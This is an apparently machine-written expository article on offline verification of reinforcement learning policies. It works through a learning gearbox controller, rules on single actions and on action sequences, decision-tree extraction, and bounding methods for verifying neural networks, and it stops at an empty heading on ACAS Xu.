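# Offline verification of reinforcement learning systems: single actions, action sequences, learning algorithms and training data

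## What can be checked before a learned policy is deployed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the program collects more reward over time. Engineers apply reinforcement learning to driving, robotics and energy systems, where a bad action can break equipment or hurt people, so they want to know what a policy will do before they deploy it.

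Offline verification is the attempt to prove such things in advance. The term covers several different tasks, which a small example helps to distinguish. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum (Van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), describes automatic gearbox software that learns when to shift.

### A gearbox that learns to shift

The gearbox controller observes the car's rounded speed, the engine's revolutions per minute (rpm) in steps of 500, and the current gear. It can shift up, shift down or stay in gear. Its goal is to reach 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) as quickly as possible. It receives a large reward for reaching that speed, which shrinks the longer the car takes, and small rewards for the current speed to guide learning along the way. It receives a large penalty if the car is still below 30 metres per second after 40 seconds,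 or if it takes an action that would break the gearbox, such as shifting down at high rpm.

This problem is tiny by the standards of the field. It has 31 speeds (0 to 30 in whole metres per second), 11 rpm values from 1,000 to 6,000, and five gears, which makes 31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 states, some of which no real car could occupy.

Rewards measure only the immediate result, and a shift that costs a little speed now may pay off three seconds later. The learner therefore estimates *values*. The value of a state is the total reward the policy can expect from that state onward, with later rewards counting for less. Q-learning, the algorithm in the gearbox, stores an estimate of this kind for every pair of state and action. The estimates form the *Q-table*, which here has 1,705 × 3 = 5,115 entries. After each step the algorithm moves one entry towards what it has just observed:

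$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. Suppose the entry for shifting up at 12 metres per second, 4,000 rpm and second gear is 4.0. The shift earns a reward of 0.5, and the best entry in the next state is 5.0. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bracketed term is 0.5 + 4.5 − 4.0 = 1.0, and the entry rises to 4.1.

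In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest entry in the table. A learner that did only this would never find out whether another action was better, so training also requires *exploration*. The gearbox controller uses the ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest entry otherwise.

The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. An MDP assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, and earlier history adds nothing. Whether this holds depends on what the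 designer includes in the state. It doesn't hold for the gearbox state, which leaves out the slope of the road. Two cars with the same speed, rpm and gear will behave differently if one is on the flat and the other is halfway up a hill, and the last few seconds of driving would help to tell them apart.

An *environment model* describes which states can follow an action and how likely each one is. Model-based learning starts from such a model. Model-free learning, which the gearbox uses, works from experience alone, though van Wesel and Goodloe point out that engineers can build a model from the same experience during training.

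The penalty for breaking the gearbox is not enough to ensure safety, because it lowers the entries for harmful actions only where the learner has tried them or has tried something that leads to them. In a state that training never reached, all three entries still hold their starting values, and the highest may well belong to the harmful action.

### Tests, proofs and counterexamples

Test runs can miss such a state. If a policy makes a bad shift on one trip in a million, engineers who simulate 10,000 trips have a 99% chance of seeing none. Van Wesel and Goodloe quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who made the general point in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Marzari and colleagues say the same of learned policies, whose failures often occur in rare conditions or only after many steps.

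Verification aims to establish whether a property holds in every case in a stated set. One standard technique is *model checking*, which explores all possible executions of a discrete model. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), it either confirms that every execution satisfies the property or produces a *counterexample*, a concrete run that breaks it. For the gearbox, a counterexample might be a single state of 3 metres per second, 2,000 rpm and first gear, with the highest entry on "shift down". Falsification only searches for a counterexample, and failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

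A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Many methods compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. These methods are sound but incomplete. If the engine can reach at most 5,900 rpm after a certain shift, but the method computes an upper bound of 6,200, it cannot prove a limit of 6,000, although the limit holds. Declaring a policy safe after 10,000 clean trips is unsound, because the policy could still fail on another trip.

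### Policies that stand still and policies that keep learning

A proof about a program is guaranteed to hold only while the program stays the same. Van Wesel and Goodloe conclude that conventional verification makes little sense for a system that keeps learning after deployment, because each update can invalidate everything proved before it.

A *frozen policy* avoids the problem. Engineers stop the updates to the table, set ε to zero, and fix how the controller breaks ties between equal entries. The same state then always produces the same action, and the policy is ordinary software, except that it was learned rather than written by hand.

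The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction, between "learned" AI, which is static in operation, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. Designers can assure a learned system before use, and must repeat the assurance for every later version. The agency considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning system, so assurance has to address the learning itself. It treats how to do this as a research topic.

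European rules have been slower to cover reinforcement learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the first rule proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled examples and leaves reinforcement learning to a later extension. A later draft concept paper (EASA, 2026), open for comment until August 2026, includes guidance on reinforcement learning.

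### Four kinds of offline check

Van Wesel and Goodloe list four things that engineers can check offline. The list is useful mainly because each item requires different material.

*Single-action rules* have the form "From all states in this set, never do this action". Checking one requires only the frozen policy, because what the car does next doesn't matter. If the policy is a table, the engineer can look up the action for each state in the set, but a neural network requires specialised verifiers.

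*Sequence properties* concern sequences of states and actions over time. Checking them requires a model of the environment as well as the policy, because the policy determines the action in each state but the environment determines which state follows. Without a model, any state might follow any other, so no sequence of states can be ruled out. If the model is an MDP, engineers can state the requirement in a probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "the probability of ever reaching this state is below one in a thousand", and check it with a tool such as the model checker PRISM.

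*Data-independent properties* belong to the learning algorithm. The standard example is convergence, which means that the algorithm's estimates approach fixed values in the long run. Convergence can be proved from the algorithm's definition and stated conditions on the data it will see, without a particular dataset or a finished policy.

The last item on the list is whether *assumptions about the training data* are true. These are easier to check offline than in operation because all the data are available at once. Some checks are simple, such as whether a variable stays within its expected range or whether its distribution is lopsided. Other assumptions are hard to check even with the full dataset. Van Wesel and Goodloe include among these the assumptions that samples are independent, that they all come from the same distribution, and that similar inputs have similar outputs (*proximity*).

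The division between single actions and sequences is still in use. Marzari and colleagues sort the current literature into "step-wise" and "multi-step" work, and describe step-wise tools as the most mature. Their survey covers policies after training, so it excludes proofs about the learning algorithm and checks on the training data.

### The gearbox requirements, sorted

The memorandum sets eight requirements for the gearbox. With a frozen policy they sort as follows.

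| Requirement | Kind of check | Material |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no downshift in first gear | Single-action rule | Frozen policy |
| R2: no upshift in fifth gear | Single-action rule | Frozen policy |
| R3: the controller does not cause the engine to exceed 6,000 rpm | Sequence property | Frozen policy and environment model |
| R4: the controller does not cause the engine to fall below 1,000 rpm, except in first gear | Sequence property | Frozen policy and environment model |
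| R5: no two shifts in immediate succession | Sequence property | Frozen policy and environment model |
| R6: no shifting too quickly | Sequence property | Frozen policy and environment model |
| R7: learning converges | Data-independent property | Definition of the algorithm |
| R8: the rate of convergence has a bound | Data-independent property | Definition of the algorithm |

R3 forbids a result, the gearbox causing the engine to exceed 6,000 rpm, rather than a single action such as shifting down at high rpm. Suppose the engine turns 1.5 times as fast in second gear as in third at the same road speed. A downshift from third to second at 4,500 rpm then raises the engine speed to 6,750 rpm, which is over the limit, while the same downshift at 3,500 rpm raises it only to 5,250. The policy doesn't contain this ratio, so it has to come from a model of the car. Because that model will usually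 be probabilistic, van Wesel and Goodloe weaken the requirement so that the probability of exceeding the limit through the gearbox's actions must be at most $10^{-5}$.

R5 and R6 mention only actions, but checking them offline also requires a model. Van Wesel and Goodloe make them exact by listing the forbidden patterns. R5 rules out up–up, down–down, up–down and down–up. R6 rules out any two shifts with fewer than η "stay" actions between them. The designer chooses η, and if it is at least 1, R6 includes R5. A frozen policy that shifts up at 4,500 rpm in both second and third gear breaks R5 only if the first shift can leave the engine at 4,500 rpm. It probably cannot, because an upshift normally lowers the revolutions, but the table does not contain that fact about engines.

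No requirement falls under the fourth kind of check, because the designers take assumptions about data for granted rather than demand them of the controller. The assumptions are listed separately below.

### Why the memorandum checks most of this at runtime

Van Wesel and Goodloe assign only R7 and R8 to the offline stage and propose to check R1 to R6 while the car is running, because their gearbox keeps learning. Any entry in the table may change after the next step, and exploration adds random actions. With ε at 0.1 and a random choice among three actions, the controller would attempt a downshift in about one of every 30 decisions it makes in first gear, however good its table had become.

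Runtime verification monitors a system while it operates. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* describes how engineers specify which traces of behaviour are acceptable and generate a monitor from that specification. For R1 and R2, van Wesel and Goodloe suggest rechecking only the states whose table entries an update has changed. If the table satisfied the rule at the start and every change passes, the rule still holds after any number of changes. This check works only if the controller never acts at random. They also suggest an alternative, in which a monitor intercepts each illegal action and makes the controller choose again. This leaves exploration almost unrestricted but tightly couples the controller and monitor.

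Freezing the policy lets engineers check all six requirements offline, though some are harder to check than others. They can check R1 and R2 by reading the table. R3 and R4 require an environment model both offline and at runtime, since a runtime monitor must also predict the result of a bad shift in order to stop it. R5 and R6 are harder to check offline. A runtime monitor can look at the last few actions and block a shift that comes too soon, with no knowledge of the car. Offline, those actions have not happened yet, so engineers must use the model to predict them. Offline checking gives engineers an answer before anyone drives the car, but a frozen gearbox will not adjust to a worn clutch, and a retrained one has to go through the checks again.

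R7 and R8 also change meaning. Convergence helps predict how a gearbox will behave later if it keeps learning on the road. Once its table is frozen, convergence is a reason to expect that training produced a good table, but engineers can check whether the table obeys R1 to R6 without relying on convergence.

### The assumptions underneath

Every one of these checks takes something for granted, and van Wesel and Goodloe write down what. They sort the gearbox assumptions into four groups:

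- Environment: the road is never steeper than 20%, and the controller operates only when the car moves forward.
- Platform (the rest of the car): the engine and gearbox work as expected, the engine can handle 1,000 to 6,000 rpm, sensor readings are accurate to within 5%, and sensors do not fail.
- Data: similar inputs have similar outputs, the underlying relationship is smooth, and no adversary interferes.
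- Algorithm: learning converges.

Convergence is thus both a requirement (R7) and an assumption. The proof concerns the algorithm in theory, and van Wesel and Goodloe warn that such guarantees may not hold in practice, so they must also assume that their own learner converges.

The groups form a hierarchy, with the environment at the bottom, then the platform, then the data, and the algorithm at the top. Assumptions in one layer can depend on any layer below. For example, a speed sensor may be 95% accurate only within a certain temperature range, so an assumption about the platform depends on the weather. If the car trains in deep cold, the sensor's error may exceed 5%. The training data then contain wrong speeds, and Q-learning may converge, as proved, to a table that is right for those data but wrong for the real car. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises fails because of the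 temperature, three layers below the algorithm.

The same thing can happen to the policy checks. Suppose engineers have proved R4 using a model of the car on slopes of up to 20%. On a 25% slope, the car loses speed faster after an upshift, and the engine may drop below 1,000 rpm even though the proof is correct. R3 depends on sensor accuracy. If readings can be 5% too low, an engine at 6,000 rpm may show 5,700, so a proof about readings must keep them at or below 5,700 to protect the engine. Even R1, which needs no model, depends on a working gear sensor. If the sensor reports second gear while the car is in first, the policy can pick a downshift that its table permits, and the gearbox receives a command that R1 is meant to prevent.

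Offline checks can catch only some of these failures. Engineers can search the training data for negative speeds or for rpm outside the permitted range, but they cannot search it for steep roads, because the recorded states do not include slope. Van Wesel and Goodloe would measure slope with an accelerometer during operation, and they regard violated environment assumptions as an early warning because so much else depends on them. Platform assumptions are harder to measure at any stage, so designers often build the car to tolerate faults instead. Assumptions about the data, by contrast, may be feasible to check only offline.

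## Rules about single actions: what they say and how to check them in a table

A single-action rule consists of a set of states $X$ and a set of forbidden actions $U$. A policy $\pi$ satisfies the rule if

$$\pi(s) \notin U \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in } X.$$

The policy breaks the rule if it picks an action from $U$ in even one state in $X$, however rarely the car reaches that state. For R1, $X$ contains every state in first gear and $U$ contains only "shift down". For R2, $X$ contains every state in fifth gear and $U$ contains only "shift up". A rule that requires an action has the same form, with every other action in $U$.

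Marzari and colleagues state the same problem for a neural network $f$, using a set $Y$ of unsafe outputs. The network breaks the rule if some input $x$ in $X$ gives an output $f(x)$ in $Y$. When the outputs are action values, $Y$ contains all outputs in which a forbidden action has the highest value.

### Reading the gearbox table

The earlier count of 1,705 states covered speeds only up to 30 metres per second, the speed the controller trains to reach. Cars can go faster, so we assume the table covers 0 to 60 metres per second, which gives 61 × 11 × 5 = 3,355 states, or 671 in each gear. R1 and R2 concern 671 states each.

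To check R1, a program takes each first-gear state in turn, reads its three entries and finds the highest. If the highest belongs to "shift down", the program records the state. Three of the rows might look like this:

| Speed (m/s) | rpm | Down | Stay | Up | Result for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | Broken |
| 8 | 4,500 | −9.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | Satisfied |
| 45 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Depends on how the controller breaks ties |

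After checking 671 states and 2,013 entries, the program has either proved R1 or listed every counterexample. The method is sound and complete, and takes a fraction of a second. The same method works for R2.

Engineers can also guarantee the rule by removing forbidden actions before the controller chooses one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes aircraft collision-avoidance software that excludes inadmissible advice, such as a climb immediately after a strong descent, before it picks the action with the highest value. If the gearbox controller removes "shift down" from its options in first gear, R1 holds whatever the table contains, and engineers have to verify only the few lines of code that remove the option.

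### Hard cases for the definition

The third row of the table contains a tie. If training runs end at 30 metres per second, the learner never visits the 30 × 11 = 330 first-gear states above that speed, so their entries all keep their starting value, here zero. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, assume a fixed way of breaking ties, and in their worked example they choose the action with the lowest index. Under that convention, the same table gives 330 violations of R1 if a gearbox programmer lists the actions as down, stay, up, but none if "stay" is listed first. Engineers can treat the tie-break as part of the policy or check the stricter rule that no action tied for the highest value is in $U$. The stricter rule still holds if someone later reorders the list.

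Some policies choose at random, with a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action. The rule can then mean either that forbidden actions must have probability zero or that their probability must stay below some limit $\delta$. Many neural policies compute their probabilities with softmax, which gives every action a probability above zero, so they cannot satisfy the strict version unless the software removes the forbidden actions first. Under the weaker version, with $\delta$ at one in a million, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each make 1,000 decisions a day in first gear could still average nearly one illegal downshift a day.

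Leftover exploration causes the same problem and is easier to miss. If someone leaves ε at 0.001 instead of zero, about one in 3,000 first-gear decisions will be a downshift, but a program that reads only the table will report that R1 holds.

Because of sensor error, one true state of the car can lead the controller to any of several rows in the table. Suppose the car is doing 20 metres per second at 4,200 rpm and both readings can be off by 5%, so the speed reading is between 19 and 21 and the rpm reading is between 3,990 and 4,410. After rounding to the nearest whole speed and the nearest 500 rpm, the controller may look up any of six rows. This doesn't affect R1 and R2, because their sets already contain every speed and rpm value in the gear, but it does affect a rule such as "never shift down at 5,500 rpm or above". An engine at 5,500 rpm can give a reading of 5,225, which rounds to 5,000,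 so engineers must add the 5,000 rpm rows to $X$. This increases the number of states the rule covers from 610 to 915.

Marzari and colleagues also describe methods that bound the probability of an unsafe action when the input is uncertain. This probability comes from the uncertainty in the input, so it can be above zero even for a deterministic policy.

A policy with memory may act differently in two situations that look the same. If the gearbox controller stores its last action, then speed, rpm and gear no longer determine its next action. Including the memory in the state solves this. Three possible last actions triple the table to 10,065 states, and each rule then applies to 2,013 of them. R5, the ban on two shifts in a row, also becomes a single-action rule in this table. This method works only while the memory is small. A recurrent neural network carries a list of real numbers from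 one step to the next, with too many possible values to enumerate.

Finally, a rule can hold just because it covers no states that occur in driving. Suppose an engineer wants to forbid downshifts above 100 kilometres an hour and writes "speed > 100", but the table stores metres per second. No row has a speed above 60, so $X$ is empty and every policy passes. $X$ can also contain only states that never occur, such as first gear at 45 metres per second. Counting how many states in $X$ appear in recorded driving is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

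### Tables with millions of rows

Aircraft collision avoidance is an example of enumeration at a large scale. ACAS Xu, a system for drones, gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed its tables from an MDP rather than by trial and error, but the tables have the same form as a Q-table. They store an expected cost for each state and action, and the system chooses the action with the lowest cost. The state includes the previous advisory, so there is one table for each of the five possible previous advisories, and each table covers nearly 90 million states.

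Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, consider it too computationally demanding to verify rules directly on the tables. They write each state as 30 bits and convert each table into a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time and stores identical parts only once. This shrinks a table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisory. To check a rule, a program computes the set of states in $X$ for which the diagram gives a forbidden advisory. The rule is proved if this set is empty; otherwise, every state in it is a counterexample.

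They applied this to ten rules from earlier work on neural networks that imitate the tables. Four of the ten failed on at least one table, and the counterexamples were real entries in the original tables. The earlier team had verified the rules on only some of the 45 networks, so part of the discrepancy may come from cases that nobody had checked. The networks also copy the tables imperfectly. Boniol and colleagues compared five of them with the tables and found that they matched on 92% to 99% of the states that need no manoeuvre, but only 57% to 70% of the states that need one.

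Christensen and colleagues correct such copies by running a network on every grid point of a simplified collision-avoidance table and storing the table's correct answer wherever the network is wrong. Any rule proved for the table then holds for the combined system at every grid point, but the comparison doesn't prove that it holds between them. The gearbox avoids this problem because it rounds every reading to a row of its table.

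### Where rules come from

If the reference table itself violates a rule, either the table or the rule is wrong, and no verifier can show which. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the higher-level rules should count as the ground truth for ACAS Xu.

Some rules are hard to dispute. R1 and R2 follow from the mechanics of a gearbox, which has no gear below first or above fifth. Christensen and colleagues take their input ranges from aviation standards and require the system to match the table in every grid state.

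Rules for human drivers are harder to translate. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the examples "do not behave erratically" and "do not take actions that are unexpected by other drivers". Nobody knows exactly which property the first describes, and any precise version may leave out behaviour that people would call erratic. An engineer might settle on "never shift down above 4,000 rpm". A controller could follow this rule and still hold second gear at 5,900 rpm for a minute, and it might break the rule just by shifting down to overtake. Learners also often find solutions that no person would have considered, so nobody thinks to forbid them. "Erratic" usually describes a pattern over time, which no rule about single actions can express.

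### Turning a neural policy into a tree

A neural network has no table rows to check, and its inputs are often continuous. One way to check it is to replace it with a *decision tree*, a series of questions such as "is the engine above 4,250 rpm?" that ends in a *leaf* with an action. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states. To check R1, a program tests whether the region of any leaf labelled "shift down" includes first gear. If none does, R1 holds at every speed and rpm value, and no grid is needed.

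Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to imitate a network, which they call the oracle. It works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy in the environment. This is the oracle in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label every visited state with the action the oracle would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
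3. Draw a training sample in which important states appear more often.
4. Train a new tree on the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. The first two steps come from an older algorithm, DAGGER. They are needed because an imperfect tree drifts into states that the oracle would never visit, and it has to learn what to do there. VIPER's own contribution is the weight in step 3:

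$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the oracle, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in that state and then following the oracle. The weight is the value lost by taking the worst action. If the $Q^*$ values of three actions in a gearbox state are 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, the weight is 0.2. If they are 5.0, 4.5 and −20, because one action would break the gearbox, the weight is 25, and the state is 125 times as likely to be drawn as in the first case.

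Bastani and colleagues show that counting a policy's disagreements with the oracle is not enough to judge how much reward it will earn. They construct a problem in which one policy differs from the oracle in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. Their theorem on how much reward the imitation can lose assumes a kind of training that decision trees don't allow, so it doesn't cover VIPER.

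VIPER worked well on small problems. For the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, it produced a tree of 769 nodes that played perfectly, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues then measured how far each of five states could shift before the tree changed its action. This is a single-action rule in which $X$ is a box around the state and $U$ contains every other action. Each measurement took less than 3 seconds. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Reluplex was checking a separately trained network, so the times don't compare two forms of the same policy. Harder tasks need larger trees. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

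### What a proof about the tree covers

A proof about the tree covers the deployed policy only if engineers deploy the tree itself. It does not apply to the original network, because VIPER compares the two only on sampled states. Either one can fail in a state where the other does not. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree won every test game, but a verifier found a starting position from which its paddle could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed from others.

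They repaired the tree by hand, adding one node, and then proved that it never loses. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automates such repairs by continuing training from states that lead to a violation. It also shows that a proof covering a few steps may not extend to longer runs. Bastani and colleagues had proved that a three-node tree could balance a pole on a moving cart for the first 10 steps. König and colleagues trained new trees with VIPER and selected three with near-perfect scores. All three passed the 10-step check, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps, and one failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. These properties concern sequences of actions, and they remain hard to verify even when every single action is easy to look up.

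Other work has tried to make the trees smaller. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that extracted trees often remain too large for people to understand reliably. They simplify a tree step by step and keep a change only if a test shows that performance has not suffered. Tree size matters less when a program checks R1 than when an engineer looks for bad behaviour that no rule yet forbids. Each simplification can change the policy, so engineers have to check the rules again afterwards.

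Chang and colleagues convert the network into an exactly equivalent tree, which avoids the gap between the two. Their method works on networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The tree splits into two branches wherever a unit could be either on or off. Within each final branch the network is a linear function, and further splits separate the regions where the network picks different actions. The tree picks the same action as the network for every input, provided both break ties in the same way, so engineers can verify the tree and deploy the network. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network on one small control problem and up to 2 times as fast on another, and every conversion took less than a minute. However, the upper limit on the tree's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers,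 so engineers have to work with the network itself when it is large.

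## Proving single-action rules for neural network policies

Suppose a neural network too large to convert into a tree replaces the gearbox table. The network takes speed, rpm and gear and produces a score for each of "down", "stay" and "up", and the controller picks the action with the highest score. If the controller no longer rounds its readings, speed and rpm vary continuously, so R1 covers infinitely many first-gear states and no program can check them one by one.

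### Turning a rule into a question

The rule becomes a yes-or-no question: is there an input in $X$ for which the forbidden action scores highest? For R1, $X$ is the box of inputs with first gear, speeds from 0 to 60 metres per second and 1,000 to 6,000 rpm. The unsafe set $Y$ contains every output with

$$y_{\text{down}} \ge y_{\text{stay}} \quad \text{and} \quad y_{\text{down}} \ge y_{\text{up}}.$$

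The "≥" signs make ties count as unsafe, as in the stricter rule described earlier. If the answer is yes, the input is a counterexample. If the answer is no, R1 holds at every speed and rpm in the box.

To prove a rule that requires an action, a verifier must run one query for each alternative action. To prove that the controller always shifts up at 5,500 rpm in first gear, the verifier must rule out inputs where "stay" scores at least as high as "up", and inputs where "down" does.

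The unsafe set is easy to write the wrong way round. In an example by Marzari and colleagues, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead must never drive forward. The scores for forward, left and right are $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$. They define $Y$ as the set of unsafe outputs, but their example sets $Y$ to $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$, which describes the safe ones. The unsafe set is $y_0 \ge \max(y_1, y_2)$. With the printed condition, a verifier would report a violation for a robot that always turns away and would pass one that always drives into the obstacle.

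### Exact answers by case splitting

Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by learned weights, then sums the results and adds a constant to get $z$. Its output is ReLU$(z) = \max(0, z)$. The unit is *active* if $z$ is positive and *inactive* otherwise.

Once we know which units are active, the whole network is a linear function, and standard software can quickly decide whether any input leads to $Y$. The difficulty is that a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

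Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to avoid most of these cases. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear constraints. It gives each unit two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and at first lets them disagree. It then works as follows:

1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
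2. Look for a unit whose two values don't match, such as −1 before and 0.5 after, where the second should be 0.
3. Change one of the two values so that they match, then repair any linear constraint that this breaks.
4. If the same unit keeps needing repairs (five times, in their experiments), split the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive.

The search ends when it finds values that satisfy every constraint, which give a counterexample, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves the rule. As it searches, the algorithm narrows the range of each variable. If a unit's value before the ReLU can only be positive, the unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

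Reluplex solved each of eight simple verification problems about 300-unit networks within 93 seconds. Among the general-purpose solvers, which had up to four hours per problem, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and none of the four logic solvers solved more than two.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network once, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time.

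The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with parts $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$y = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr)$$

If all three parts are 0, then $y = 0$. If at least one is 1, the maximum is 0 and $y = 1$. The network adds up the $y$ values of all $n$ clauses, so its output reaches $n$ only if every clause is true. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The full proof adds units that keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, because a network's inputs can normally take any value in between.

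This worst-case result means that every known complete verifier will be very slow on some networks, but not necessarily on a trained gearbox policy.

### Bounds, and what to do when they are too loose

Many verifiers begin by calculating bounds on the output instead of solving the problem exactly. Consider a simplified first-gear policy with two actions, "stay" and "down". Its only input $x$ is engine speed, rescaled so that 0 means 1,000 rpm and 1 means 6,000 rpm. The *lead* $d$ of the safe action is the score of "stay" minus the score of "down". Suppose that training produced

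$$d = 0.2 + \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The rule "never shift down" holds if $d$ is above zero for every $x$ from 0 to 1.

Interval bounds track the lowest and highest possible value at each step. ReLU$(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU$(x - 0.5)$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest possible lead is therefore 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the highest is 0.2 + 1 − 0 = 1.2. Any pair of bounds leads to one of three outcomes:

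- **Proved:** the lower bound is above zero, so the rule holds throughout the region.
- **Violated:** the upper bound is zero or less, so every input in the region breaks the rule.
- **Undecided:** the bounds lie on both sides of zero, so the verifier splits the region and tries again on each part.

The range from −0.3 to 1.2 is undecided. A lead of −0.3 would require $x$ to be 0 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second, which is impossible, but interval bounds don't record that both contain the same $x$. Splitting at 0.5 removes enough of this error:

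| Range of $x$ | ReLU($x$) | ReLU($x$ − 0.5) | Bounds on $d$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.2 | Undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.7 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.2 | Proved |

The lower bound is 0.2 on both halves, which proves the rule. This combination of bounding and splitting is *branch and bound*.

If the constant is changed from 0.2 to −0.1, the rule fails for every $x$ up to 0.1, or 1,500 rpm, but the bounds on the two halves are −0.1 to 0.4 and −0.1 to 0.9, so both halves remain undecided. A single test at $x = 0$ gives a lead of −0.1, which shows that the rule fails. For this reason, many verifiers search for a counterexample with ordinary runs of the network before they calculate any bounds. Marzari and colleagues define a violation in the bounding approach as the case where every output within the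 bounds is unsafe. This is enough to show that the rule fails, but so is a single input that breaks it.

Linear bounds are tighter because they keep $x$ in the formula. Between 0 and 1, ReLU$(x)$ is simply $x$. ReLU$(x - 0.5)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.5 at $x = 1$ and never goes above the straight line between those points, which is $0.5x$. This gives

$$d \ge 0.2 + x - 0.5x = 0.2 + 0.5x \ge 0.2,$$

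which proves the original rule without any split. An upper bound on $d$ needs a line that stays below the second ReLU, and here there is a choice. The line 0 gives $d \le 1.2$, while the line $x - 0.5$ gives $d \le 0.7$, the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of such lines automatically to tighten its bounds.

Standard relaxations introduce small errors at each unit, which build up from layer to layer in a deep network. Rosen (2026), in *$(\text{DNN})^2$*, describes these relaxations as overly conservative. One known formulation of the problem avoids these errors but is NP-hard to solve. Rosen proposes an approximation to it that gave consistently tighter bounds than the usual method of its type and often matched the exact answer.

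Verifiers can split on inputs, as in the example, or on whether a unit is active. Splitting on inputs works well when there are few. A small colour image has 3,072, and halving each one's range would produce $2^{3072}$ pieces, so verifiers for image networks usually split on units. Splitting on units always ends, because the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed, but it may take an exponential number of splits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools now combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors.

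### The ACAS Xu networks

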